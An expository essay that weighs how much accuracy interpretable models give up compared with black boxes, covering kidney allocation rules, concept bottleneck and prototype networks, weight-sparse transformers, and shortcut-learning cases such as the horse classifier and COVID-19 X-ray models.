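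Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a thousand belongs to the set of good models, and that there are 5,000 simple models whose chances of belonging are independent. If simple models belong as often as other models do, the chance that at least one belongs is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If only one simple model in a million belongs, the chance drops to 0.5%. The result therefore depends on how often simple models are good, which cannot be determined from the size of the set alone.

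Crook and colleagues argue that Rudin has not shown that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. They add that an accurate tree may be too large to read. Even if a good small tree exists, finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The Rashomon argument still gives a team good reason to look for a simple model before assuming that none exists, but it does not prove that one does.

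### Pneumonia and credit

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that produced readable rules from the same records learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent asthmatic patients home. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps other misleading ones that nobody had noticed, so the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients.

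Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their additive model, with extra terms for some pairs of columns, reached an AUC of about 0.86, against 0.85 for a random forest. It also learned the asthma pattern, but as a separate term that doctors could see and remove. Removing it would probably lower the AUC on the old records, because asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. The safer model can therefore look slightly worse on a held-out test.

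In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest premised on a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, asking entrants to train a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model, which was 73.8% accurate, while the best black box reached 73%. The entry won a prize, but its lead is weak evidence that it was more accurate, because the standard error of such a figure would be about 0.9 points on a test set of 2,500 people. Rudin more fairly reports the result as no difference in performance.

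### What the benchmarks found

Two successes could be lucky picks, and larger comparisons reduce that risk. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all of them extensively, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. An additive model may still be less accurate than the best black box on a particular table.

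An earlier comparison, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), used ten datasets of 500 to 250,000 rows. Additive models generally did at least as well as the two black boxes, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. However, the comparison limited XGBoost to trees three questions deep, and deeper trees might have done better on some datasets.

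Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared both kinds of model on the same real data, covering 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better on the most frequently reported measures. Networks tended to do better on tables with more rows and columns, though this advantage had narrowed over time. Many of the papers did not fully describe their data or the size of their networks, so the review does not establish exactly where the advantage begins.

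Averages also hide small but consistent gaps in accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.917 for four kinds of black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and attributes the difference to interactions between features.

### Where the cost fell in kidney allocation

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual cases in kidney allocation where readable rules lose accuracy. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from deceased donors are never transplanted. Coordinators normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can place it faster by offering it out of sequence, but that bypasses patients with higher priority. The models therefore predict the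 probability p that a patient will accept the kidney within 100 offers.

The researchers assigned a loss of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence, and a loss of β to needlessly removing an easy one. If p is the probability that a kidney is easy to place, the expected loss is 1 − p for keeping it in sequence and βp for removing it. These are equal at p = 1/(1 + β), so with β = 0.5, a kidney should be removed from the sequence if p is below two-thirds.

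The models were trained on data from 100,674 kidneys and tested on 21,574 others. XGBoost was right about 81.5% of the time, a random forest 80.1% and a single decision tree 78.8%. Using only the standard clinical score for donor kidneys gave about 73.9%. The tree thus achieved nearly two-thirds of XGBoost's improvement over the clinical score.

To get closer, Pollack and colleagues combined the tree with 80 rules taken from the random forest. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for p and recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. If the tree and the forest rules agree, or only one of them makes a recommendation, the system follows that recommendation. If neither makes one, or they conflict, a human expert decides what to do with the kidney. In the test, XGBoost took the expert's place.

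| Source of the recommendation | Kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules agree | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Tree only | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Forest rules only | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or they conflict | 1,393 | none | 70.4% |

The readable rules were almost as accurate as XGBoost for the four-fifths of kidneys on which the tree and the forest rules agreed. The figures in the table imply that the rules made roughly 290 more mistakes than XGBoost overall, about three-quarters of them on the 3,060 kidneys for which only one source made a recommendation. These hard cases were most common among kidneys of middling quality, while clearly good and clearly poor kidneys were easy for every model.

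The overall loss of 1.3 points still matters in practice. Of 2,738 kidneys that had good clinical scores but were discarded, XGBoost flagged 2,079 for faster placement and the combined system flagged 1,920. That is 159 fewer kidneys that might have been transplanted, although nobody knows how many of them a patient would have accepted.

The system's interpretability is also debatable. A person can check any single rule, but 113 rules or groups of rules contribute to its recommendations, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Readable rules did prove useful when the researchers had an AI agent compare them with medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight. Six of these concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do well after transplantation despite poor test results. The models had learned from past decisions in which such kidneys were hard to place. As with asthma,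 correcting these rules could lower measured accuracy, because the test measures agreement with past decisions.

### The labour that comparisons leave out

Benchmarks usually give every algorithm the same finished table and compare the scores. They leave out the work of making a model readable, which Rudin acknowledges can be considerable. Part of it is computation. The program that found the three rules for reoffending solves a problem of this form:

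minimise over f: (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × size(f)

With λ = 0.01, another rule is added only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. Mathematical shortcuts cut the time for the Florida data to under a minute, but other kinds of model remain difficult.

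*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Methods that search explicitly for small models took significantly longer to train. On yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and measurable properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best on it, so a team may have to try several.

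Expert time is probably the larger burden. Someone who knows the field must decide what counts as readable, choose or construct the columns, and investigate odd results. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped him. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each column in two datasets. The researchers kept the five columns that people understood best from the ten most predictive, and report that accuracy stayed high. The raters were volunteers rather than the intended users, so a hospital would have to repeat the survey with its own doctors or patients.

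Rudin argues that in high-stakes work an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Crook and colleagues agree that such work justifies the expense, but say that for a fairer comparison, if one team gets a year to refine an interpretable model, another should get a year to reverse-engineer a black box. They propose adding time to the trade-off between performance and explainability. With more time a team may improve both, but in any fixed amount of time it may still have to choose between them. A benchmark that varies only the algorithm cannot show which team would have the safer system after a year.

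### When the gap is near zero

The accuracy gap between interpretable and more complex models tends to be smallest when the columns are meaningful, their effects are mostly additive, and chance plays a large part in the outcome. Pneumonia deaths and credit defaults both depend on events that no column records, so even the best model makes many mistakes and a simple one can come close. Small datasets also narrow the gap because they give a complex model less opportunity to learn real interactions.

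A larger accuracy gap is more likely when a table has many rows and columns, when interactions matter, or when the team insists on very few rules. The gap also depends on which black box is used for comparison. Doohan and colleagues stopped collecting papers in November 2024, and most of the networks they reviewed were of an old, basic type. *OmniTabBench* (2026) includes newer networks such as TabPFN, which its developers pretrain on many artificial tables. If the newer networks prove more accurate on a given task, an additive model that matched the older ones may no longer be good enough.

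A team can measure the gap by training both kinds of model on its own data. Rudin suggests that any organisation introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. The team should compare the models on difficult cases as well as on average, because the kidney rules did almost as well as XGBoost overall but much worse on a few thousand kidneys.

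All of this assumes that someone has already recorded the relevant information in useful columns. One column in the kidney data gives the percentage of the organ's tiny filters that are scarred, which a pathologist estimates by looking at a biopsy under a microscope. A model that received only an image of the biopsy would have to learn to recognise the scars itself.

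## Does an interpretable model lose accuracy on images, sensor data and text?

An image of a kidney biopsy has pixels instead of a column for scarring, and one pixel means very little by itself. A pixel that shows a scar in one patient's image can show healthy tissue in the next if the slide lies slightly further to the left. An additive model could still fit a curve to every value in the image, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and nobody could say what the curves meant. Dropping most of the pixels would not help, and Rudin herself says that sparsity makes no sense for pixels. Other raw data have the same problem. One echo from a car's laser scanner gives only the distance to something, and the word "no" in a radiology report means little without the words after it.

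An interpretable model for images, sensor data or text usually needs two stages. The first turns pixels or words into parts that a person can name, such as a scar, a wing or a cyclist. The second computes the answer from those parts by a rule that a person can follow, often a weighted sum. A neural network performs the first stage, which usually remains a black box.

Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision and that the field has no clear definition of interpretability. She still claims that engineers can build some forms of interpretability into a vision network without losing accuracy. Her main example is a network that compares parts of an image with stored examples.

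### Prototype networks

A bird expert who identifies a sparrow in a photograph will often point to the head or the throat and explain why it matters. Chen, Li and colleagues built networks that work in a similar way. They take an ordinary image network and add a prototype layer at the end. During training, this layer picks out patches of training images as prototypes for each class, perhaps the head of one blue jay and the feathers of another. The network also learns a measure of similarity between patches. For a new image, it finds the patch that best matches each prototype j and records the similarity s_j. The score for class c is

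score_c = Σ_j w_cj · s_j

where the weight w_cj sets how much prototype j counts towards class c.

Rudin shows a photograph that such a network labels as a clay-colored sparrow. The evidence comes from the photograph's similarity to four prototypes: a head, a throat, some feathers, and an abdomen with a leg. The user sees each prototype beside the matching part of the new photograph. This is not a post-hoc explanation, because the network adds up these weighted similarities to choose the label.

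The similarity measure, however, comes from layers that nobody can interpret. Suppose a prototype network for detecting collapsed lungs matched a patch of a patient's X-ray to a prototype patch containing a chest drain and part of a rib. A radiologist who saw the drain might well suspect a shortcut, which is an advantage over a score alone. But she could not tell from the two patches whether the drain, the rib or the contrast between them produced the match.

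Rudin reports that prototype networks have been "approximately as accurate" as the black boxes their developers derived them from, though harder to train than ordinary networks. She gives no figures with this claim about accuracy, and "approximately" could cover a difference that matters in a clinic, where a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 15 more wrong answers for every 1,500 patients.

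### Concept bottleneck models

A prototype is a picture, and the user has to work out what it stands for. A concept bottleneck model uses words instead. Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020 for networks that first predict named concepts and then predict the answer from them. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a model that looks for "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" before it predicts melanoma. The calculation has three steps:

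1. An image network, called the backbone, turns the image into a list of feature values a.
2. A concept layer turns a into a score g_k(a) for each concept k.
3. A linear classifier computes a score for each class r as Σ_k W_kr · g_k(a).

A doctor who disagrees that a concept is present can set its score to zero and see whether the model's answer changes. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows a skin lesion that the model wrongly classified as basal cell carcinoma. The model had given a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which were not there. Setting that score to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

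The 2020 models needed training images on which people had labelled the concepts. Later researchers avoided this work by taking concepts from public knowledge databases or having language models propose them, with mixed results. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that the proposed concepts included "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show. Even sensible concepts may omit whatever distinguishes two diseases, leaving the final classifier without enough information to tell them apart.

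### How information leaks past the concepts

A concept score is a number, and it can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the backbone produces two feature values, a₁ and a₂, and the concept layer computes

"yellow legs" = a₁ + a₂

"blue wings" = a₁ − a₂

Half the sum of the two scores is a₁, and half their difference is a₂. The final classifier can therefore recover both features and combine them exactly as the last layer of a black box would. In such a case, which researchers call leakage, the explanation would still list legs and wings, even though the developers could have picked any other names without changing the answers.

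The same algebra works in large models once there are about as many concepts as features. De Santis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a concept layer with random, untrained weights recovered black-box accuracy. In other experiments, random words did about as well as concepts chosen by people or language models.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the models' design. The model has to predict each concept from an internal value, but it computes its answer from these internal values, which may also contain other information. The paper's alternative also requires the model to predict each internal value from its concept. The more accurately it can do this, the less other information the value can contain.

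Another remedy limits how many concepts can matter to an answer. De Santis and colleagues define the contribution of concept k to class r as the size of g_k(a) · W_kr, and count the fewest concepts needed to reach 95% of the total. If five concepts contributed 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the count would be three, because the largest three add up to 9.5 out of 10. They average this count over all images and classes.

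Limiting the number of concepts per answer does not always work, as the researchers found with an earlier method for classifying birds. That method assigned concepts to particular species and labelled them only on images of those species. Even with random words as concepts, it came close to black-box accuracy using only one or two per answer, because a label that appears only on blue jays is in effect another name for "blue jay". When the researchers labelled every concept on images of all species, accuracy dropped substantially.

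### What the bottleneck costs

De Santis and colleagues reasoned that a trained black box has already learned useful concepts, so they extracted a dictionary of candidate concepts by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations. For each candidate, they showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activated the concept and ten that did not, and asked it to name the concept. GPT-4.1 then marked the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, and the researchers trained a new concept layer on these labels. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $12 for the 73 concepts in the skin-lesion model.

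They compared the result with the original black box on three sets of images, and with older concept methods. The table includes one of these methods, from 2023. The number of concepts is the average needed to make up 95% of the total contribution.

| Images | Black box | 2023 method, 5 concepts | De Santis and colleagues, 5 concepts | De Santis and colleagues, average for 5 to 30 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
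| Birds, 200 species | 76.7% | 58.1% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 79.4% | 61.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Skin lesions, each type counted equally | 75.4% | 64.3% | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

The black-box model was the most accurate on every dataset. With five concepts, the new concept model was less accurate than the black box by 3.0 percentage points on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. The skin test had about 1,500 images, so the concept model made roughly 100 more mistakes. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because each accuracy figure has a standard error of only about one point. Some lesion types are much rarer than others, but the gap is still 5.2 points when each type counts equally. Neither measure separates missed melanomas from false alarms, which a clinic would need to know before accepting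 the lower accuracy.

Allowing more concepts recovers some accuracy, but not necessarily because the added concepts are informative. On the bird images, real concepts did no better than random words once the model used about ten. Even with fewer, random words did much better than guessing. The loss of accuracy from relying only on what the concepts mean is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

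The concept scores are also least reliable in the medical test. Measured against GPT-4.1's labels, their average AUC was 0.90 on birds and 0.81 on skin lesions, falling to 0.67 for the worst tenth of the skin concepts. No dermatologist supplied those labels, so a high AUC shows only that the concept layer agrees with GPT-4.1. A black box still produces the scores, so it could detect "irregular border" through some shortcut that the final weights would not reveal.

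De Santis told MIT News plainly that black-box models "still outperform ours".

### Weight-sparse transformers

Concept bottlenecks make only the last step of a model's calculation readable. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to make all of it readable, so far in small models trained on computer code. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, predicts the next token and uses a mechanism called attention to bring forward information from earlier tokens.

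In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. OpenAI describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

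The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. For each task, a pruning program searched for the fewest components that could still reach a target loss, usually 0.15, with all the others held at their average values. The remaining components and their connections form a circuit. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical p of about 86%.

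The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

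Reading a circuit can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that had the same loss on general Python code, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of comparable ability, because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models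 are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A team with a fixed amount of computation would therefore get a much weaker model if it insisted on sparsity.

Most of a sparse model is still unexplained. The researchers closely studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated a similar task for single weights. They set one weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on fresh text. Rules held up reliably for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4%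 in two ordinary ones. Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the sampled weights in each sparse model had no rule that passed the test.

A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. But the pruning program also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". On another task, Drori left one type of prompt out of the pruning. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, but many of the circuits got almost all of them wrong. Drori attributes these failures to the pruning, not to sparse training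 itself. They may be partly due to Drori setting the removed components to zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. An engineer could use this method to keep the efficient ordinary model, but the sparse one would then be a post-hoc explanation and, as with other such explanations, might not match the ordinary model's calculation.

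### A concept layer in a self-driving car

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional have applied the bottleneck idea to a robotaxi. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in September 2026. The car's planner is a neural network that turns camera and laser-scanner data into a path to follow. The researchers kept its earlier layers unchanged and replaced the last one with a classifier for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", followed by a new layer that makes the driving decision from those concepts. They used 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes to train the new layers to predict the concepts and imitate the original planner's decisions.

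On a private track, the car kept stopping as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. CW-Net's output showed that the planner was not properly set up to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because a separate emergency braking procedure took over. Beaudouin and colleagues had imagined a car that alerts its driver when it has not recognised a cyclist. CW-Net came close to this, at least for a driver who already knew which concept to look for.

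Motional's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* goes further and says that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the system can name it. The cyclist test is a counterexample, because the emergency procedure is not part of the planner. Even within the planner, concept scores could carry extra information, as they do in image models, and MIT News mentions no test for this leakage. The published results also include errors in classifying the concepts, according to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

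The team evaluated CW-Net on a large driving benchmark and reports that adding the concepts did not compromise the car's driving. MIT News repeats that conclusion but gives no scores with and without the module. In the track tests and a larger online study, people predicted the car's behaviour better with the explanations, but neither experiment compared how safely the car drove.

A perfect copy of the original planner would also choose the path into the cyclist, so imitating that planner is a modest standard. A stronger comparison would be to run both versions through the same difficult scenes and count collisions, near misses and unnecessary stops. According to The Rundown AI, the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept that the team has tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner.

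### Rudin's claim against the figures

The best available figures for concept bottlenecks do not support equal accuracy in computer vision. With short explanations, the 2026 models were three to seven points less accurate than a black box on the same images, and the gap was largest on medical images. Rudin claimed only that some forms of interpretability do not reduce accuracy, so a prototype network might still match its black box, but "approximately as accurate" is too vague to test.

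The older results give some support to Rudin's argument that people give up on interpretable models too early. On birds, the 2023 method with five concepts lost 18.6 points against the black box, and the 2026 method lost 3.0 against the same one. Much of the earlier loss must have come from how the 2023 method chose or learned its concepts, rather than from using concepts at all. Another few years of work might close the remaining gap. The random-word experiments make such progress hard to judge, though, because a model can also close the gap by leaking more. A claim of equal accuracy for any bottleneck model needs a second result showing that accuracy falls sharply when the concepts are meaningless.

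Some comparisons that would help test her claim are missing. De Santis and colleagues built their models from finished black boxes, so they measured how much accuracy a bottleneck removes, but not what a team could achieve by designing an interpretable vision model from the start with the same time and money. Their black boxes were also versions of ResNet, a design from 2015, and the loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller with a stronger network. For text, the sparse models show that equal performance on Python code is possible at enormous expense, but this is weak evidence about radiology reports. In medicine, the skin-lesion test covers one dataset, and its concepts came from a language model. A fairer medical trial would have specialists choose and label the concepts, and would count missed cancers separately for the concept model and the best available black box.

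## Why are explanations called only a first step?

A team that wants the most accurate image model will usually still end up with a black box, and will have to rely on post-hoc explanations of its outputs. Researchers who develop such explanations are often modest about what they achieve for safety. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, call their analysis "a first step" towards confirming that a system is trustworthy. The reasoning behind the phrase runs roughly like this:

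1. A network's accuracy on test data does not show why it succeeds.
2. An explanation can reveal that it succeeds for the wrong reasons.
3. Explanations cover only the cases that somebody examines, may not match what the network computes, and put no limit on how often it fails.
4. A safety-critical network therefore needs further evidence before anyone relies on it, however good its explanations look.

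The argument is sound, but it does not follow that every network needs an explanation, because there may be other ways to find out that a network succeeds for the wrong reasons.

### The horse classifier

Around 1900, a horse named Hans became famous for seeming to count. He was actually reading his questioners' faces, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see them. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers now use "Clever Hans" for models that rely on shortcuts. The best-known example involves pictures of horses.

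*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics about small patches of an image and feeds them to a linear model. The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. It measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't. For horses, the network scored 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5%, which gave little reason to prefer either.

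The researchers then drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score backwards through the model, dividing it among the parts that produced it, until every pixel has a share. The network's map was bright on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's was bright in the bottom-left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

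Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse.

The model that relied on the tag was not a neural network, so the case is weak evidence about how often networks take shortcuts. But the network also took a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain blue sky there, and the network had learned to treat plain padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 kinds of object, and found it only when a program grouped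 similar heat maps together. Samek and colleagues report that the same program later revealed that the VGG network relied on a watermark to recognise garbage trucks.

### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, many papers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way to find out what they learned. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from CXR14, the American collection that contained the chest drains. The X-rays with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two collections could therefore distinguish X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school that in such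 a case a system can "just learn to recognize datasets" (Allen School, 2021).

The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the same two sources. On X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, they lost half their predictive performance. If that means half their advantage over guessing, an AUC close to 1 would fall to about 0.75. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on held-out images and poorly elsewhere, even though both the positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the hospitals defined a case did not explain it.

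DeGrave and colleagues next drew saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted image edges, arrows, or the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect on either image than the letters did. These results come from a single pair of X-rays, but they leave little doubt that the network used the letters.

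Testing at new hospitals did not expose every shortcut. Patients' shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in both the American and Spanish data, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy in Valencia. Networks could also detect a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help them wherever COVID-19 was more common in one sex. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease, and that explainability should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

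The models probably did little harm. Imaging Technology News reports that at least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, possibly just for research, and that DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

### What the explanations contributed

In the COVID-19 case, the first sign of trouble was the drop in accuracy at new hospitals, and nobody needed an explanation to see it. Edited images then provided the most convincing evidence of what the models relied on, as they had with the copyright tag. Such experiments don't require looking inside the model. The heat maps were useful because they suggested what to edit. An X-ray contains countless details to swap, and in almost a decade of using the horse photographs, nobody had thought to remove the tag.

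Such suggestions can also come from checking the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network, when there is no output to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that each respond to one suspected shortcut, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular public COVID-19 dataset and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. However, this method can find only shortcuts for which someone has built a detective.

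### What a good explanation leaves open

Samek and colleagues distinguish interpreting a model from certifying it. An explanation applies to an input that someone already has, but certification has to cover every possible input. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per channel, the number of possible inputs has more than 360,000 digits. No one can review an explanation for each, which is partly why Samek and colleagues suggest adding formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers a whole set of inputs.

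They also warn that a right and a wrong strategy can produce the same explanation. The two-input network from earlier, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), gives a full score to any patient with a visible lung edge, a chest drain or both. Compare it with h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which requires both signs:

| Patient | Score from f | Score from h | Integrated gradients for f (edge, drain) | Integrated gradients for h (edge, drain) |
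|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung edge and drain | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Lung edge only | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

A doctor who sees explanations only for treated patients cannot tell these networks apart, yet h would miss every untreated collapsed lung. Shapley values for these patients don't distinguish the networks either. Deletion does, because removing either sign from the treated patient lowers h's score but not f's. A large network has many more possible strategies, and nobody knows which combination of methods would be enough to tell them apart.

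Good explanations are also weak evidence of how often a network will fail. Suppose reviewers examine heat maps for 300 randomly chosen images and see no shortcut. If the network used a shortcut on 1% of images, the chance of seeing none in the sample would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even if the heat maps are perfectly faithful and the reviewers miss nothing, they can conclude only that the network probably uses a shortcut on fewer than 1% of images. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is far stricter, at one in a billion flight hours. The shortcut rate also differs from the failure rate, since a network that relies on the right part of an image can still misclassify it when it is blurred.

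Explanations also do not show whether a team has found every shortcut. Samek and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, and found that it counted a broad smile as evidence against being over 60. They then trained it further on about 260,000 photographs of celebrities. The share of people it placed in the correct age group rose from 56.5% to 63.0%, and it no longer made the mistake about smiling. But it now seemed to use glasses as a sign that a man was old. Samek and colleagues recommend repeating the process until the network relies only on meaningful features of the face. However, a team that finds no more shortcuts may still have missed one, as happened with the aeroplane padding.

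### What certification specialists left open

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, approached the subject from the side of industry. The white paper's contributors included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. They thought that explanations could give a certification authority confidence in a system and help operators control it. But they also reported that there were no concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct, and they left five questions open:

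- How can engineers ensure that operators are able to relate an explanation to what they already know?
- How can they give operators exactly the information they need in the time available?
- How far does certification require explainability?
- When is an explanation acceptable, and how can anyone measure how much confidence it deserves?
- How should investigators explain what happened after an accident?

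The question of acceptability matters most for the first-step argument because an assessor who has no standard for rejecting a bad explanation cannot give much weight to a good one. These specialists also treated the need for explainability as an open question, and thought that explaining a network's internal logic could even be counterproductive when an operator has to take over quickly.

Delseny and colleagues raise the further difficulty that if someone produced a nearly complete causal account of what a network does, that account might be able to replace the network. An explanation thorough enough to settle the safety question could therefore make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation leaves things out, other evidence is needed to cover the gaps.

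### Three meanings of "first step"

People who call explanation a first step may mean that it is necessary but not sufficient. On this reading, nobody should rely on a network until it has an explanation and has passed other checks. DeGrave and colleagues take this view of medical networks when they call explainability a prerequisite.

They may instead mean that explanation is useful but unnecessary, like a debugging tool that helps developers find faults they might also have found in other ways. A network that passed sufficiently demanding tests could then go into service without being explained.

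"First" can also refer to time. Borg changes the slogan "Safety first!" to "Explainability first!" because engineers achieve safety only after considerable work, and outside assessors want to understand the safety argument before they certify anything. But Borg mainly wants engineers to explain why the whole system is safe. A safety case might do this without explaining any individual output, so his slogan gives little support for requiring heat maps.

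### Could testing be enough?

Some medical ethicists reject a general requirement for explainability and compare networks with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. On this view, a hospital may use a network it cannot explain if trials have shown that the network is reliable for a specific task and better than the alternatives, and if someone keeps checking its performance.

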